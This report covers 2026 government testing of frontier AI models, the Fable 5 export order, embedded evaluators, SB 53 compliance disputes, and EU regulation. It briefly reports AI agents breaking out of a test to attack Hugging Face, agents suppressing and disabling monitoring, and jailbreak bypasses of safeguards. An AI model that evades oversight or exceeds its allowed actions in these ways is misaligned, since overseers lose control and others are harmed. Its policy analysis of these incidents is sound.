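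The tests themselves were also a problem. In March 2024, Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that lawmakers and executives were settling on testing as their plan for dangerous models. It also reported that many researchers, including METR founder Beth Barnes, feared that the plan relied on tests nobody had invented yet.

Companies then began to make firmer arrangements. In August 2024 OpenAI promised the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next frontier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The US institute, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its UK counterpart is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* describes the company as one of the first to sign voluntary agreements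 with both.

By June 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI had also submitted models to CAISI, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. This was a change for xAI, which never signed the 2023 White House commitments. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that CAISI focuses on national security risks, mainly from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

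### What the testers received

The value of a test depends heavily on which version of the model the tester gets. A tester given only the finished product can learn how well the safeguards hold but may never find out what the model could do without them. If the tester gets only an early version, it may be quite different from the one the public will use.

In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the US and UK institutes, METR and two other outside laboratories. It said outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final candidates for launch. OpenAI described the assessors as a group, so it is unclear from the answer whether both governments received both versions.

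CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, before and after release. It found two new security flaws that could have let an attacker impersonate users under certain conditions. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which summarises OpenAI's account.

The British institute, AISI, concentrated on biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. It received unreleased variants of the models with some safeguards removed, OpenAI's internal policies, and access to the reasoning steps of the models that monitor for misuse. The two teams met weekly. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded with changes ranging from stricter policy enforcement to retraining a model.

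This is good access by the standards of 2024, and the findings clearly improved the products. But OpenAI describes only repairs. It does not mention delaying or cancelling a launch because of a government's findings, and it chose which results to describe.

Anthropic let governments test the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards in the weeks before launch. That total covers all the testers, so it doesn't show how much of the testing governments did. None found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict the model.

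### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Ten days before it restricted Fable 5, the government chose a voluntary approach. President Trump had planned to sign a broader draft of his executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, but he put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of early access to a model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, and the signed order allows up to 30.

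The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text that Trump signed on 2 June, sets up the process in this order:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass it and are therefore "covered frontier models".
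3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is likely to be covered.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

Latham & Watkins gives 1 August as the deadline for agencies to design this framework. The 30-day period ends when the first trusted partners receive the model, which could be well before the public does, although some news reports described it as a review before release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered three would still comply.

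The order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI might test it under its separate agreement with the developer. The order explicitly rules out reading this part of it as authority for a mandatory licence, and a developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule in it.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

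Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

On Friday 12 June, officials telephoned Anthropic. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the company received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

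Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported the shutdown shortly after midnight. Anthropic obeyed the order at once and went further than it required.

In its statement that day, Anthropic also objected that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

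Administration officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Officials said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more powerful model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic said that the technique had found only vulnerabilities that weaker models could also find, and that in one case it had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried, including some from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration.

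Anthropic's claim is more specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could check it fairly easily. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself. When the legal site Just Security examined the case, the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not weigh the government's evidence against Anthropic's.

They also disagreed about how Anthropic behaved on the day. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" and said it had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A second person familiar with the calls said it had dismissed the first warnings. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. One official said officials had been told that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness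 retreat and could not be reached. The source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Fable 5 was still running when the formal order arrived. Fox Business doesn't say when the first call took place, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic had let the 90 minutes pass. Even if it had, it would have been declining an informal request, not disobeying an order, though such a refusal may explain why officials issued a formal order so quickly.

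### How the order ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington and held daily talks with officials. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government restored access to Mythos 5 before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 was less protected. This is understandable because Mythos 5 was going to known organisations that defend critical infrastructure, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

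The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also wrongly flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If Anthropic is right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the filter inconveniences users for little safety benefit. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware also reported that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended, but the account of CAISI's favourable verdict comes from Anthropic.

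Anthropic also made new promises to the government. It will give officials earlier access to models and their safeguards, assign engineers to help with the tests, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for government research. The promise of earlier access applies to models that "materially advance" what AI can do in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic did not say who decides which models qualify. If Anthropic decides, the promise has the same weakness as many of the safety frameworks.

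### Was the order lawful?

The Commerce Department usually publishes lists of the goods and technologies that companies need a licence to export. Here it used an "is informed" letter, with which it privately tells one company that a particular export needs a licence even though the published rules don't require one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. But this letter covered every foreign national in the world, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of US export powers of its kind.

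Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

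Lawyers raised several doubts about these grounds:

- The regulation on military intelligence covers users in a defined set of countries, but the letter covered all foreigners. Harvard Law Review found this mismatch odd and noted that the letter never explained which military uses the models made possible.
- A customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives the model itself. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that remote use of software is not an export.
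- Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power already.
- Earlier rules on AI covered model weights. Mayer Brown thinks this may be the first time the department has treated a model itself as a controlled technology.

The government also has a reasonable argument. Export law defines "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. According to Lawfare, this definition arguably covers some of what a model writes. If so, the government could restrict dangerous answers even though the model never leaves Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown adds that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

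That argument supports an order aimed at particular countries or outputs much better than it supports a ban on every foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign staff in California. A narrower order would have been hard to enforce on a product open to the public, which may be why the department didn't try one. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the case was still pending when the government lifted it, so no court had tested the order's legal basis while Anthropic was obeying it.

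The letter did not formally conflict with the executive order of 2 June, which says only that its own section on frontier models creates no power to require licences. The Commerce Department relied on older laws. This legal distinction makes little difference to a developer, because it can take part in a voluntary process and still receive a compulsory order days after a launch. Several of Fox Business's sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new approach.

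### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was about to launch a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners and that OpenAI agreed. Mayer Brown quotes a 26 June announcement from an unnamed developer that had shown the government its models' abilities in advance. The developer said it would start with a "small group of trusted partners" whose names the government knew, and called this a "short-term step" before a wider release in the following weeks.

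This is the clearest case in which government access changed a release, although it is not known whether a particular test result prompted the request. OpenAI could legally have refused, because the request was not an order. But OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its newest products, which gave it a strong reason to agree, so it is hard to call the decision freely made.

Officials' request to OpenAI shows that they were also worried about its model, which is some evidence that the administration was not singling Anthropic out. Some observers had suspected it was, partly because the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Still, officials only made a request of OpenAI, before its launch, whereas they issued Anthropic a legal order after its model was already out.

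### Evaluators inside the companies

Government testers mostly see a model shortly before its release. On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to go further by embedding independent evaluators in Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies later signed the White House Accord, which asks for an outside auditor but not for that much access.

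Outsiders had already done some work of this kind. METR lists a three-week exercise, published in March 2026, in which one of its staff attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October it published a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with the research group Redwood. Both exercises found new weaknesses. The September pledges implied that outsiders would stay longer and see much more of the company.

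| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Who | Six METR employees | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and records, which differ by project |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | Mostly staff whom OpenAI has approved, though assessors can ask for others |
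| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | The internal messaging system, and anything outside the agreed scope |
| Publishing | No veto; Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information, and METR can object publicly | Assessors publish after OpenAI removes confidential information |

Anthropic has largely done what Amodei promised, though so far with only one evaluator. The terms come mainly from Anthropic's announcement, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported. It also says that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as talks went on. The ban on seeing model architecture is a real gap. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because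 evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong enough reason.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is another of Anthropic's evaluators, but it is reviewing only one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic had first named the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the work. Accenture plainly does not meet the standard that a group of evaluators argued for in an open letter, which is that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

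On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. These reviews don't yet show what embedding a team at Anthropic adds, because METR had reviewed earlier Anthropic reports without one, and it keeps the embedded team's work separate from its other projects with the company.

OpenAI's programme is substantive but falls well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a scope that OpenAI concedes is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Transluce will have six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role seems closer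 to a contractor's than an inspector's.

The limits on conversations with employees may matter most. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This protection is useful, but it won't help if an employee is too nervous to raise the problem. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that interviews with staff help evaluators find their blind spots.

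Before it signed the agreements, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a copy of a CNBC report. Two of them believe OpenAI fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, later called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

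OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That is partly fair, and the company could have offered nothing. But Anthropic gave METR far more a month earlier, when it had no standards to follow either. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI can often approve individual members of assessors' teams. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but this criticism is based on the published terms.

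Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the bigger omission is that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. By contrast, METR may publish findings about Anthropic's practices without Anthropic's approval. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models. OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement with METR for a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring, though they have not settled its scope.

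## Have developers complied with California's frontier AI law?

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have published the main documents that SB 53 requires, but it is much less clear whether the companies do what those documents say. Critics' most serious public allegation is that OpenAI broke its own rules with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. Their interpretation of those rules appears to be better than OpenAI's, but California has not said whether it agrees with them. By mid-November 2026 there was no public sign of a penalty or lawsuit under SB 53 itself.

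### What a developer has to do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Duty | Who owes it | Deadline | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review it yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Attorney General |
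| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | On or before release | Attorney General, against large developers |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Attorney General |
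| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Attorney General, against large developers |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers; for large ones this includes statements about following their frameworks | At all times | Attorney General, against large developers |
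| Do not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers or violations | All frontier developers; large ones must also run an anonymous internal channel | At all times | Mainly the employee, in court |

Most of these duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes a chatbot that harms its users in separate incidents, even if it harms more than 50 people in total.

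SB 53's whistleblower rules are strong but cover few people. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the rules protect only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and only when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. Two former OpenAI employees say they were fired over contact with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. SB 53 would probably not cover that contact, because outside evaluators aren't among those recipients.

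In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) describe the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The Act is much weaker on verification, since it requires no audit and gives no agency a new power to inspect a developer. The state must therefore rely on what companies send it, what employees report and the Attorney General's ordinary powers to investigate. Ziosi and her co-authors, one of whom now works at the state office that receives the incident reports, accept that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

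### What the companies have published

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a compliance plan, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI wrote a framework for the law the same month. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework, and Google and Meta also had frameworks. The Act doesn't require a new document if the published framework covers all ten required topics.

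System cards can serve as the reports on new models. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, and Google published a model card with Gemini 3.1 Pro later that month.

It is less clear whether Google complied when it updated Deep Think on 12 February. If the update ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the Midas Project suspects, and that model is above the computing threshold, Google published its report a week late. If it ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, as Google said, compliance depends on whether the update counts as a "substantially modified version" of that model. SB 53 leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides that.

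Outsiders can't check whether companies have filed their summaries about internal use on time, or at all. The summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and the Act exempts them from the state's public records law.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three kinds of hacking test: competition puzzles, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and multi-step operations inside a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass the thresholds on all three. OpenAI considers this necessary but not sufficient for a "High" rating in cybersecurity, and it gave the model that rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model was that capable.

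To guard against misuse by people, OpenAI then trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and set up automated monitors that send risky traffic to a less capable model, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. The dispute concerns separate safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's accusation five days after the card came out. The argument has five premises:

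1. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. OpenAI doesn't dispute this.
2. OpenAI's framework for this purpose is the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not appear to have disputed this either.
3. The framework requires misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in cybersecurity. OpenAI says this is a misreading.
4. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. This is OpenAI's own statement.
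5. OpenAI released the model without those safeguards. Its defence is that it did not need them, and Gallagher notes that it acknowledged in the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

If all five are true, OpenAI broke its framework and therefore the law. Almost everything depends on the third.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified the intended meaning in the system card. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. A spokesperson said the company was confident that it complied with SB 53.

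The Midas Project's reading is better supported than OpenAI's. Nolan and Gallagher both describe the framework as requiring the safeguards once a model is High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI relies on a later document, the system card, to explain the second condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and two other outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. There is some sense in OpenAI's second condition, because a model that hacks well but can't pursue a plan for long is less likely to do serious damage by itself, so safeguards against a rogue model matter less. That supports adding the condition to the framework, but doesn't show that it was already there. A court might still give some weight to what OpenAI says it meant.

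OpenAI's case has a weak point even on its own reading, because it concedes that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It treated uncertainty about the model's cybersecurity capabilities as a reason to assume the model was dangerous, but it relied on proxy tests to assume that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The Midas Project noted that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In the system card, OpenAI itself credited GPT-5.3-Codex with "proficiency in autonomous operations" in its hacking tests and "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". These descriptions don't prove that the model met OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, but they make it harder to assume that it didn't.

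The claim of ambiguity may also give OpenAI only limited protection. SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements, but not a failure to comply with a framework. An honest belief in its own reading could therefore defeat a charge that OpenAI misled the public and still leave it liable for the breach, though the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

No authority has publicly ruled on the dispute. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The state would have to prove several violations to obtain the "millions of dollars" in penalties that Nolan mentions.

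After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard. Fortune described the safeguard as covering "large-scale internal deployment". If that is its scope, any breach over GPT-5.3-Codex could have begun when OpenAI's own staff started using the model widely, possibly before the public release. The July attack involved newer models, so it can't show that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards, but it does make the risk they address much less hypothetical.

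### Anthropic's two documents

OpenAI faced a possible legal claim because its critics could treat its main safety policy as the document that is enforceable under the law. Anthropic reduced its own risk of such a claim by writing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
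| Purpose, according to Anthropic | To comply with SB 53 and other regulation | To set out what Anthropic thinks best practice should be |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research |
| Penalty for breaking it | Up to $1 million per violation | None directly |

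In its December 2025 announcement, Anthropic said its compliance framework describes how it evaluates models in tiers, approaches safeguards, protects model weights and responds to incidents. It said much of this had evolved from practices it had followed for years. It also said its voluntary policy would continue to reflect its view of best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

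Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy and says it defines risk tiers without attaching any binding safeguards to them. That doesn't contradict Anthropic, since a company can describe its approach to safeguards without promising any particular one. The framework is probably also lawful, because SB 53 requires it to describe how the developer applies safeguards but doesn't specify which safeguards or how strict they must be.

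The compliance framework covers a somewhat broader range of risks than "minimal" suggests. According to Anthropic's account of its voluntary commitments, the framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, while the voluntary policy has no thresholds for either. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation, so Anthropic seems to have written the framework with other regulators in mind as well.

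The best argument for keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from the one the law requires is that companies will promise less if they can be penalized for breaking any promise. A separate voluntary policy lets a company state ambitious goals it might miss. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, has described SB 53's requirements as little more than adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. A company that puts its strongest commitments into that plan takes on legal risk that a more cautious rival avoids.

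The case against is that Anthropic had promoted the law as a way to make voluntary practices stick. It wrote in the same announcement that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it abandoned its commitment to pause, which was in the voluntary document. The statement was not exactly wrong, because Anthropic did this openly, but SB 53 had not prevented it. Combining the voluntary document with the framework required by the law would not have prevented it either, since the law lets a company weaken its framework.

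The division matters more for promises that Anthropic still has in force. If it fails to produce a Risk Report that its voluntary policy requires, it breaks a public promise but probably no law. Anthropic's approach is a reasonable way to organise legal compliance, but it gives the public less legal power to enforce the policy that Anthropic presents as the better guide to safe practice.

The state may still have some power to enforce the voluntary policy. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens by describing itself as a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". The Attorney General could argue that the policy fits the definition even though Anthropic calls it voluntary. Anthropic could answer that the Act requires only one framework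 and that it has published one. No court appears to have considered the point. The ban on misleading statements is a surer basis for enforcement, because it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, in any document.

### How many incidents have companies reported?

Nobody outside the state government and the companies knows whether developers have complied. The Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports with anonymised totals from 1 January 2027, and individual reports are exempt from public records requests. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, noted that the Office had not yet released its reporting system and that companies should use the contact details on its website in the meantime.

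The first total could well be close to zero, because the definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow. There are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.

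After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That is easy to accept for the first three kinds of incident, since there are no reports that the attack killed or injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is more arguable. The agents were in a cybersecurity test, but OpenAI had not designed it to make them break out and attack another company, so it would matter a great deal whether they "deceived" OpenAI or simply got past a weak barrier.

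A later disclosure looks closer to the fourth kind. According to the state's complaint, as summarised in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because these agents were at work inside the company, the exception for tests might not apply, but the state would still have to show deception and a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI may have reported the matter to the Office, but the confidentiality rules prevent the public from finding out from the state.

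Governor Newsom has in effect conceded that the threshold is too high. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hacks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also asked them how to require independent verification of safety frameworks. Verification would address the larger gap, because even under wider reporting rules the company would still have to discover an incident and decide whether it qualifies.

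### Enforcement so far

California has been building the capacity to enforce its AI laws. In February 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was setting up an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). At the time, his office was investigating xAI over sexualised images that its chatbot Grok had produced, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover. After the summer's hacks, he said his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*.

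Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, but apparently not under SB 53. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law and seeking $2,500 per violation. That law also covers illegal business practices, so the state might still use the case to argue that OpenAI broke SB 53. When Bonta sued, the accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex was nine months old, and the state had not said publicly whether OpenAI's reading of its own framework was right.

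## How have developers responded to regulators in the European Union and China?

Most leading Western developers have cooperated with the European Union's AI regulators, at least formally. Nearly all of them signed the EU's code of practice, and all the companies that received the first formal requests for information replied. The European Commission has not announced whether any of them broke the AI Act, but by early December 2026 it was reportedly preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. In China, ByteDance and Alibaba moved to switch off some of their products shortly before stricter rules took effect.

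### The duties and the code

Article 53 of the AI Act sets out the basic duties for general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds further duties for models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks.

| Duty | Who owes it | Where the detail is |
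|---|---|---|
| Document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it | All providers, except for some open-source models | Code, transparency chapter |
| Adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law | All providers | Code, copyright chapter |
| Publish a summary of the training data | All providers | A separate Commission template |
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses | Systemic risk only | Code, safety and security chapter |
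| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Systemic risk only | Code, safety and security chapter |
| Report serious incidents | Systemic risk only | Code, safety and security chapter |
| Secure the model and the hardware that holds it | Systemic risk only | Code, safety and security chapter |

Several of these duties are vague in the Act. For example, Article 55 says only that a provider must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is much more specific. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to send an initial report within two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A hack that injures nobody can therefore require a report in Europe, even though California's definition of a critical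 safety incident would probably exclude it.

Signatories must still obey the Act, but signing the code gives them an accepted way to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission also promised signatories "reduced burden and increased legal certainty", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). If the Commission later fines a company, the European Commission's *Article 101* requires it to take the company's commitments under the code into account.

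### Who signed, and who refused

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. No large Chinese developer appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. xAI said it supported the safety chapter but called other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation and described the copyright provisions as overreach. Google worried that the rules could slow product approvals and expose trade secrets, but signed.

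Meta's objection about scope has some merit, because Article 55 of the Act requires evaluations but doesn't say that outsiders must carry them out. The detailed requirement for outside evaluators is in the code, which also allows exceptions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, nevertheless told journalists in Lisbon that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Signatories have accepted the code's requirement, but Meta could still argue that it doesn't apply to companies that haven't signed. Meta must still meet every duty in the Act, and xAI has to show by some other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

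A signature is also a poor guide to how a company will behave. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that EU regulators have questioned most, both signed.

### The year before enforcement

For the first year that the duties applied, the European Commission could not fine a model provider or demand access to a model. It relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it still describes as its "first tool of choice". The Commission says that companies supplied information in these meetings and that most of the relevant providers are implementing the code. It is the only source for the claim about implementation, and it hasn't said how it checked.

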